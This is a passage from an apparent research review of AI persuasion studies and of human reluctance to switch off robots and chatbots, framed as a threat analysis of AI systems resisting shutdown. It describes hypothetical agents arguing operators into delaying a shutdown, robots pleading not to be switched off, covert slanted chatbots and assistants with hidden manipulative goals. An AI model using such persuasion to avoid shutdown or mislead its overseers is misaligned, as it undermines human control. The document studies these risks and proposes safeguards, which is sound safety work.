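Each participant rates their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign participants to chat with a persuader or to join a control group, whose members chat with an AI about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

The control group is needed because people often answer the same question a little differently the second time. If the average rating rises from 40 to 54 among people who met a persuader, and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the persuader's effect is 12 percentage points. A few large shifts or many small ones could produce that average, so it doesn't mean that 12 per cent of people changed sides.

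### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled persuaders who had strong reasons to win. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three were about British policy questions, and a typical conversation in those three lasted 14 minutes.

The AI's first human opponents were 132 ordinary online workers. The researchers then ran a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. The next group was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, and were paid for about eight hours of research. The last group was 19 professional canvassers, who earned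 £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best four persuaders in each skilled group won between £250 and £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how their persuasive effect compared with the AI's.

| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
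| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead comes from a comparison within one experiment, so that row adds up to slightly more than the others.)

Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The most persuasive human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI's.

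The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions in which 43 of the debaters used a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they used about 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily have been chance.

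Limiting the AI's message length and speed worked much better. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The slower AI presumably understood people as well as the fast one did. If that understanding had given the fast AI its lead over world-class debaters, the slower AI should have kept some of that lead, but it kept none. It still matched the debaters and had about twice the effect of ordinary online workers, so it was reasonably good at choosing what to say.

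Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage came from the number of claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slower, restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the restriction changed both the length and speed of replies. Long, instant replies may also leave people less time to think of objections.

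The researchers had also prompted every AI to rely on information, so these experiments did not test an AI that tried to persuade its partner by understanding them. By contrast, in 71 per cent of the humans' conversations, the humans said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. This decline would matter a lot in an election campaign, but it matters less for a decision made under OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

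### The earlier record

AI looked much less persuasive in older studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between models and people, with an average gap of 0.02 standard deviations.

The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the differences in results are probably partly due to newer models being better. Format may also matter. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, and a person who writes a message in advance isn't disadvantaged by being slow. If AI's advantage comes from producing a lot of material quickly, we would expect people and models to perform about equally in that format. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed several factors together, models did relatively better in conversations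 than in single messages, though they warn that seven studies are too few to support much of this analysis.

### What each ingredient adds

The best evidence on what makes language models persuasive comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, also published in *Science*). In it, 76,977 British adults talked to language models about 707 political issues, while the researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant.

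| Change | Estimated gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.50 |
| Program that picks the most persuasive reply, added to open models | 2.32 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a simple prompt to persuade | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Program that picks the most persuasive reply, added to developers' own models | 0.63 |
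| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o probably comes from post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. The gap is more than twice the gain expected from a tenfold increase in computation.

Personalisation, which means fitting a message to facts about its recipient, had the smallest effect. The researchers tried three methods: putting the participant's first rating and written reasons into the prompt, training models on conversations labelled with personal details such as age and party, and giving those details to the program that picked replies. No method produced a gain of more than 1 point. The study was large enough to estimate the average gain fairly precisely, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64 points.

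However, a model without this information still read everything the participant wrote over about seven turns, and people often volunteer what they want, as they did with o3 in the MindGames experiments. The 0.43 points therefore measure what the information adds to a conversation, not the whole value of understanding the person.

The program that picked replies is a better test of whether modeling people gives influence over them. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and the program chose one. The imagined agent that drafts a hundred messages to its operator would work the same way. The program raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o.

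The replies the program chose led to about 1.15 more claims per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each extra claim is associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion, so the added claims would account for only about a seventh of the gain. This calculation is rough because the estimate comes from comparing prompts, but it suggests that the program had learned something about people besides the fact that factual claims persuade them. The program helped the developers' own models much less, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

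Prompts based on psychological research did surprisingly badly. One told the model to use moral reframing, which means presenting a case in terms of the listener's own moral values. Another told it to use deep canvassing, which means drawing out the listener's experiences without judging them. Both prompts worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

### More claims, more of them false

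About 81 per cent of the claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The models probably made false claims because they were making so many claims. Telling one model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

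Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would have an effect of about 16 points. It would make 22 claims in a conversation, of which six or seven (nearly 30 per cent) would be false. An operator could check some of the claims against the logs, but perhaps not all 22 in half an hour.

People are also bad at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up. A model that makes a large number of claims to an operator could therefore mislead them without any plan to deceive, and the operator might still feel well informed.

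### Why personal data sometimes seems to help

Some studies have found larger benefits from personal data. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reports that messages ChatGPT wrote to match people's psychological traits influenced their attitudes and intended behaviour in advertising, politics and health.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either a person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64 per cent of the time. Without it, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human, and having the information did not make human opponents detectably more persuasive.

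Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 with personal data also beat GPT-4 without it, the comparison that isolates the effect of personalisation. Their *Author Correction* (September 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the corrected difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.07). The plausible effect of the data ranges from slightly lowering the odds of greater agreement to more than doubling them. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, so the study can't rule out either a large benefit or none.

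If the benefit is real, the design of the debates may explain why it was larger than in the British experiments. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose which argument to make. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data affected which issues it raised, since its writing style hardly changed. Participants also argued for a randomly assigned side, so their messages revealed little about their real views. A few facts about a person could help more under those conditions than after several minutes of honest conversation.

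*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) was a small experiment that also used short messages, but with another kind of personal data. In it, 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset, and in half of the conversations the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size. In the part of the study where participants did not know this, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole study, people moved towards its view in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without.

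But only the chatbot with the data had instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone, and those instructions might have produced some or all of the difference. That chatbot also asked fewer questions, which may have made it sound more confident.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes two studies of donation appeals. In both, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Appeals tailored correctly to the recipient raised more than generic ones in only one of the studies. Given how often models were wrong in AISI's guessing game, an agent that tailored its messages to such guesses would often misjudge its operator.

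### From opinions to actions

Stopping an AI system requires action, and people who change their opinion don't always act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14,779 British adults, using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to open a separate website and enter their name and email address.

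A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. AISI's summary of the research gives the larger effect as a rise from about 21 to about 40 per cent.

The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. The most effective way to get signatures, which added 23.7 points, was to let the model choose among all the techniques as the conversation went on, including appeals to emotion, requests for small commitments and concrete plans for when to act.

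The volume of information therefore seems to explain changes in opinions better than changes in actions. Knowledge of people may also matter, since a model that understands the person it is talking to should be better at choosing a technique. But the mixed approach beat the best single technique by only 2.5 points, possibly just because it tried more techniques. The experiments did not compare models with and without personal data.

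The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, whereas the changes of opinion came mainly from people who didn't. An operator who already dreads an expensive outage is like the supporters. An agent would not have to change that operator's mind, only turn the reluctance to shut it down into a decision to wait.

The first experiment also included a choice that resembles leaving a system on. Participants had raised money for the organisation behind the petition and could redirect it to another charity. Those who had talked to a persuasive AI were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money where it was.

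The fourth experiment against human experts measured donations. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, so this kind of information can move people to act. About four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor Claude had a detectable effect on a new donation.

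An operator who wrongly leaves a dangerous system running has far more to lose than a participant in an experiment who risks a pound or a signature, so the operator will probably be harder to persuade.

### Assistants built to manipulate

Most of these experiments tested argument rather than manipulation, which is harder to study ethically because researchers have to deceive or pressure people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied manipulation by giving 233 participants imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after discussing them for at least ten turns with an assistant based on GPT-4o.

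One assistant tried to help. A second had a hidden goal of steering the person towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt, charm and false urgency.

In the financial problems, people moved to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 28 per cent with the helpful one (the paper's abstract gives 36 per cent). In the emotional problems, the figures were about 42 and 13 per cent. These are large effects, though the products were invented and unbranded, and a bad choice had no consequences for the participants.

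The list of tactics made no clear difference to how many people moved to a harmful option, but it may have made the assistant easier to catch. In the financial problems, 29 per cent of people who used the third assistant mentioned signs of hidden motives without being asked about them, compared with 13 per cent of those who used the second. Most people still found both manipulative assistants helpful.

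Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm without sophisticated psychology, but their design doesn't quite show this. All three assistants had data on the participant's personality traits, and the two manipulative ones were also told to reason about the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities. GPT-4o had presumably learned about guilt and charm from its training data too. The experiment therefore shows that a list of tactics adds little when a model already has this knowledge and these instructions. Measuring how much the knowledge of the person contributed would require an assistant with a hidden goal and no personality data.

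### What a better human model could still add

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that one reason more claims might persuade more people is that a longer list is more likely to include the point that matters to a particular listener. If so, a model that knows little about a person can partly compensate by making more claims.

Suppose that exactly one of 40 possible points would persuade a certain operator to wait. A model that knows nothing about the operator and makes 37 of the points has about a 93 per cent chance of including the right one. If it knows enough about the operator to rule out half of the points, its chance rises to 100 per cent. But if it has room for only 12 points, the same knowledge raises its chance from 30 to 60 per cent.

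The numbers are invented, but they fit the pattern in the experiments reasonably well. Personal data added very little when models could write at any length, and some of the evidence for a larger benefit comes from two studies that limited the model to a sentence or two. In short conversations between strangers, a better psychological model probably adds less than assumed in the shutdown argument, as long as the AI can talk freely. The second of the five steps still holds in a different form, because a model can have a lot of influence on someone it knows little about.

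An AI agent might work with the same engineer for months. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationship problems with a language model on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close the model seemed depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. The study covered only five days of advice-seeking, but it suggests that familiarity may matter more than personal information about the operator.

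As a simple safeguard, a company could also limit its agents to short, slow messages when they write to the people who can stop them. In the experiments, this limit removed the AI's whole advantage over coached debaters. But knowing the operator may help an AI most in short messages. A much larger version of Salvi's debates, in which a length-limited AI has personal data on only half of its opponents, would show how serious this problem is.

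## Persuasion outside the laboratory

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a subject with an AI that was trying to change their minds about it. In ordinary life, an AI has to wait for the subject to come up, or raise it uninvited and risk making people suspicious. A field experiment from November 2026 suggests that AI is much less persuasive under these conditions.

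### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot service much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, once people were used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

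For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The chatbot could mention UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation had already turned to a topic like jobs, taxes or automation. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, one of those groups had a single conversation, as part of a survey, with a chatbot that openly tried to change their view of UBI.

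The eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), or 0.05 points on the five-point scale that participants used. The single open conversation shifted them about ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. In an imaginary vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved about 21 per cent of votes and the covert arguments about 1 per cent, too few to distinguish from chance.

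One reason is that UBI rarely came up, although Velez and colleagues had chosen it partly because it connects to many everyday topics. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the slanted chatbot had seen it mention UBI. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economics story and some suggested questions about money, but 40 per cent of the people with the slanted chatbot still never saw UBI mentioned.

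This accounts for only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert arguments shifted the views of people who received one by 0.068 standard deviations, which is twice the overall figure but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Covert conversations contained a median of 54 words about UBI, compared with 212 in open ones, so the arguments were probably too slight. They did not seem to add up over time either. People whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as people whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views did not change any more.

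The researchers had earlier used the same service to test the effect of a hidden slant when the subject does come up. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The slanted version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine weeks.

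| What people experienced | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued about UBI, averaged over everyone | 0.034 |
| The same, for people who received at least one argument (estimate) | 0.068 |
| A covert slant on social media, when paid to discuss it | 0.17 |
| One openly persuasive conversation about UBI | 0.36 |

People who used the slanted chatbot also rated it as more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 standard deviations each. The slant therefore changed their opinion of the chatbot more than their opinion of UBI. They were less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, although they trusted it about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages.

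A determined persuader could probably be more persuasive than this chatbot was. The researchers deliberately limited the chatbot's persuasiveness through its instruction, and they did not train the models to persuade, although such training had made a large difference in the British experiments. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. The experiment covered one political issue, in which the chatbot had no stake, so it gives little direct evidence about how people respond when an AI system argues about its own future.

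### The case that real-world effects are small

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Although AI can produce arguments for almost nothing, a campaign still has to pay to find people who will read them.

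Hackenburg and colleagues had raised a similar doubt about their 2025 results, since they did not know whether people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to see little political news even when AI is everywhere.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects that should be visible if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in experiments. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that and lost badly, and in key races the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence that AI is less persuasive outside experiments, because election results have many causes and advertisements differ from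 conversations.

The chatbots that a few campaigns used to text voters are a better comparison. One campaign reported that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied engaged for an hour or more. That is two or three of every thousand voters targeted, but they spent much longer with the chatbot than most participants in experiments do.

Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on these operations covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught, and a successful one might be harder to catch.

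Most persuasion experiments show participants only one side of an issue, while voters usually hear from both. Tadepalli notes that participants also tend to treat the AI as a trusted source. They may trust it less if they suspect it is biased. Velez and colleagues cite work by DiGiuseppe and Robison, who found that language models are less persuasive when people see them as politically biased.

All this counts most against the idea that an AI system could prevent a shutdown indirectly, by persuading voters or politicians to oppose it. The system would first have to get their attention, and other people would be arguing for the shutdown.

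### The case that experiments miss the worst methods

Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, accepts much of this. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) put AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an ordinary person and that of a typical professional, giving real-world effects more weight than experiments. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (December 2026) gave separate estimates, placing AI between experts and the very best humans in the laboratory, but between ordinary people and professionals in the real world. One of Linch's reasons is that industries that depend on persuasion use language models about as much as other office work does. If models were already as good as professionals at many of the tasks in these industries, he would expect them to have spread there as quickly as they did in software engineering.

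He is still worried, partly because his definition of persuasion is much broader than the one used in most experiments. It includes lying, emotional pressure, building relationships over time, and changing what people think others are about to do. For example, a general might join a coup after wrongly concluding that all the other generals support it. A short conversation about British policy doesn't test any of this.

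Researchers from the University of Zurich ran a covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They used anonymous accounts to post arguments written by GPT-4o. According to Linch, these accounts were better at changing people's minds than about 98 per cent of the forum's real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated the quality of GPT-4o's arguments on similar topics and placed it at about the 78th percentile. Linch takes the difference as a sign that ordinary tests don't reveal everything a model can do.

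In some posts, the model pretended to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's users had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and some may have changed their minds out of sympathy for someone who did not exist. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash. Linch also calls the study unethical and unfair, but he thinks this makes it more realistic, because an AI system trying to take power would also act unethically and unfairly.

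He has a point about realism, but the 98th percentile is hard to interpret. People go to that forum to have their opinions challenged, so the model did not have to win their attention, which Simon and Tadepalli consider the difficult part. The study also measured changed minds, while OpenAI's test measured ratings of quality, so comparing them can't show how much the lies contributed. And because the researchers abandoned the study, there is no full published account that might have supported the figure.

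*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested dishonest persuasion more carefully. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for it or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief in the conspiracy substantially as well as lower it. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy found the model more informative than those who heard the case against it. But a later correction reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the conspiracy. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote it.

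Being wrong did little to make a model less persuasive, at least until somebody corrected it, but these results don't show that lying makes a model more persuasive than honest argument does.

AI models may also become more persuasive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. Linch considers it reasonably likely that AI will significantly exceed the best human persuaders in the near future, though he now thinks it more likely than he used to that fully automated AI research will arrive first. His standard for superhuman persuasion is something like being substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, which would not require hypnotic powers.

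Such an AI might not need to deceive anyone. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interest and show them the evidence. A very intelligent AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both itself and the person it is talking to. For example, if the outage from shutting down an agent would cost an engineer a bonus, the agent could truthfully point out that waiting until Monday would save the bonus. Waiting would benefit the engineer but leave everyone else bearing the risk.

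### Whether operators are more like voters or participants

The field experiment studied voters, so any conclusion about operators deciding whether to stop an AI system is an inference from comparing the two situations. An experiment with real operators could overturn that inference.

An operator's attention is much more like a paid participant's than a voter's, because reading what the system writes is part of the job, perhaps for hours a day. The chatbot in the field experiment had to wait for someone to mention money or work, but an operator regularly asks an agent how its task is going and whether an alarm is serious, which are the subjects a misaligned agent would want to mislead them about. The social media test is therefore probably a better guide than the UBI result, and the effect of a hidden slant was about five times as large in that test.

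The effect also would not have to last, because an agent can make its case minutes before the operator decides. The covert UBI arguments had an effect of about 0.10 standard deviations among people who had given the chatbot a chance to make them in the 24 hours before the final survey, roughly three times the average. Velez and colleagues picked out this group afterwards, so the larger figure may not be due to timing. But if recent arguments do have more effect, an agent's ability to choose its moment gives it an advantage over a political campaign.

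Operators may also lack independent sources of information. Unlike a voter, who can turn on the news, an operator might rely on the same model to do the work, summarise the logs and explain the alarm. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that AI could also influence a person's close allies and nearly everything that person reads. In the conspiracy experiments a correction undid the damage, but an operator will get a correction only if somebody else has seen different evidence and speaks up in time.

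It is less clear how much operators would argue back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people argued less when they thought they were talking to an AI rather than a person, and the AI persuaded them more as a result. They seemed to see little point in arguing with something whose mind they could not change. When they were told that the AI could change its mind, they argued more and its advantage shrank. Operators regularly correct their agents and see them change course, so they may argue more readily than the public does. But they may also treat an agent's progress report as information rather than as an argument they could dispute.

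Training and warnings should help operators resist persuasion by AI. Velez and colleagues cite a study by Orchinik and Rand in which even a light lesson in AI literacy helped protect people from political persuasion by AI. Operators should know far more about AI than the public. They also have to answer for their decisions, which can make them either more or less willing to shut a system down. An engineer who leaves a dangerous system running may lose their job, but so may one who shuts down a hospital's records system for no good reason, and the second mistake is usually much easier for a manager to see.

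The field experiment is only mildly reassuring about operators, because the obstacles that protected the voters were mostly features of ordinary life, and an operator's job removes several of them. A company can restore at least one by giving the authority to stop the system to someone who works from logs the system can't edit and doesn't read its messages.

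## Attachment to AI systems and reluctance to switch them off

A company can keep an agent's messages from the person who can shut it down, but not from everyone who works with the agent or uses it. Some of those people may grow fond of it and be unwilling to have it shut down, even if it never argues for staying on. Unlike persuasion, this doesn't require the AI system to have a detailed model of the operator, or perhaps any motive, because people readily form attachments to machines and a developer who wants a likeable product will encourage them.

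### Asking people to switch off a robot

Psychologists studied people's reluctance to switch off robots long before chatbots became engaging companions. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), participants played a code-breaking game for eight minutes with help from a small robot with an expressive face. The robot gave some participants clever suggestions and others poor ones, and it either asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn. Participants were told that switching the robot off would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter told them by walkie-talkie to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

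All 38 people in the final analysis switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds if it had been clever and polite, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. Each of the four groups had only 8 or 11 people, so Bartneck and colleagues advise interpreting the results with great care. A half-minute delay would make little difference in most emergencies.

In a later experiment, some people did not switch the robot off at all. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week's activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with others. A voice on a loudspeaker then told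 participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half the sessions, the robot pleaded with them not to and said it was scared.

Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Eight of the 14 who left it on explained that they had felt sorry for the robot, and six said they had not wanted to act against its will.

In this experiment, a few words of protest from the robot affected people's decision whether to switch it off far more than ten minutes of friendliness, which had no significant effect. People liked the friendly robot more and found switching it off more stressful, but most still did it.

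Horstmann's participants had a free choice, whereas an operator usually has instructions. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) told 106 students beforehand to switch the Nao robot off when they finished a task. When they went to do so, the robot asked them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark. About a third left it on, though this count seems to include people who told the experimenter they were unsure what to do.

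Some of the students had supervised the robot, some had worked with it as equals, and the rest had only talked to it. Őrsi (2024), in *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions*, reports that between 29 and 36 per cent of each group gave in, so being in charge did not make students noticeably less likely to do so. Supervisors who overruled the robot decided quickly, while those who gave in took longer.

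| Experiment | What the experimenter said | Did the robot plead? | People who did not switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | Switch it off | Yes | 0 of 38 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | You can switch it off if you like | No | 1 of 42 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | You can switch it off if you like | Yes | 13 of 43 |
| Őrsi and colleagues | Switch it off | Yes | 35 of 106 |

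The difference between the first and last rows is much too large to be chance. It may be partly because Nao looks more human than the earlier robot and its plea mentioned fear. Őrsi and colleagues may also have counted some people who only wanted reassurance. They had no group in which the robot stayed silent, so their experiment alone can't show how much the plea mattered.

Leaving a toy-sized robot running does no harm, so these participants had little reason to overcome any reluctance to switch it off. An engineer who believes that an agent is attacking another company's servers has a very good reason to shut it down. The experiments are therefore better evidence that reluctance exists than of how common it would be in an emergency.

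The effect of one person's reluctance also depends on how many people must agree to a shutdown. Suppose three operators each have a 30 per cent chance of refusing to stop a system, and they decide independently. If any one of them can stop it, the chance that nobody does is about 3 per cent. If all three must agree, the chance that the shutdown fails is about 66 per cent. Operators who have all worked with the same likeable agent might share the same reluctance, which would raise the chance of failure in the first arrangement above 3 per cent.

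How a machine shuts down can also affect how people feel about switching it off. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to switch off an industrial robot arm that had appeared to watch them sort screws for about two minutes. When the power cut out abruptly, as it normally does, most of the students described the arm as having died. When the arm first folded slowly inwards, most said it had fallen asleep. The study did not measure refusals, but a gentler shutdown might make an operator less hesitant the next time.

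### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

The closest equivalent with a chatbot is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session.

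The researchers used five settings to control how strongly replies from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B encouraged a relationship with the user. They collected thousands of pairs of replies, each containing a friendly and an impersonal reply to the same message. They used these pairs to train a steering vector, a list of numbers that they could add to the model's internal activity while it was writing. Adding the vector produced more humour, more claims to have feelings and experiences, and more personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. Written instructions can have a similar effect, but a user can often undo them by asking the model to behave differently. The steering vector was much harder to override.

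After the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the friendlier versions and come to like the colder ones more.

Attachment changed differently. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had ended. Sadness rose over the month in every group, but it rose faster among people using the friendlier versions, who were about 6 points sadder on average. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Over the same month, participants felt less and less that the model understood them.

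Research on addiction distinguishes liking something from wanting it, because people sometimes still want what they no longer enjoy. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, about 23 per cent of participants came to like the AI model less but grew sadder about stopping. The study estimates that one more person will develop this pattern for every 23 who use a friendlier version instead of a colder one. If those people also discuss personal matters with the model instead of politics, the estimate rises to one more for every 11. Using the friendlier versions for a month brought no detectable improvement in loneliness, anxiety or general wellbeing.

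Attachment was strongest with a moderately friendly model, and the friendliest setting put some people off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from ordinary Llama to the setting that produced the most attachment.

Half of the participants used a version that remembered their earlier conversations. They noticed the memory, but it made little difference to most of the results. Personal information had also added little in the large persuasion experiments. A pleasant manner may therefore be enough for people to become attached to an AI system, even if it knows hardly anything about them.

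At the end of the study, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to the model. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time but earned nothing more. Among people who had talked to the model for a month, 44 per cent said goodbye, compared with about 28 per cent of those who had just had their only session. People had not been assigned to the two groups at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Those who said goodbye had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who did not (66 points against 36). But the friendlier versions did not get significantly more goodbyes overall than the colder ones, since many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

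Saying goodbye is very different from refusing to let something end, and it may even help people accept the ending. Nobody in the study could keep the server running. In a more direct test, participants could give up part of their pay to keep the model on for another week, and researchers would then tell some of them that it had developed a dangerous fault.

As a precaution, a company could give an impersonal manner to the agents its own staff supervise. It would probably lose little, since people rated the colder versions just as helpful as the friendlier ones. It might also get more accurate reports from the agents, because steering the model towards friendliness made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. Its sycophancy score rose from 37 per cent at the coldest setting tested to 89 per cent at the warmest, a slightly wider range of settings than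 the month-long study used.

### Guilt and curiosity in companion apps

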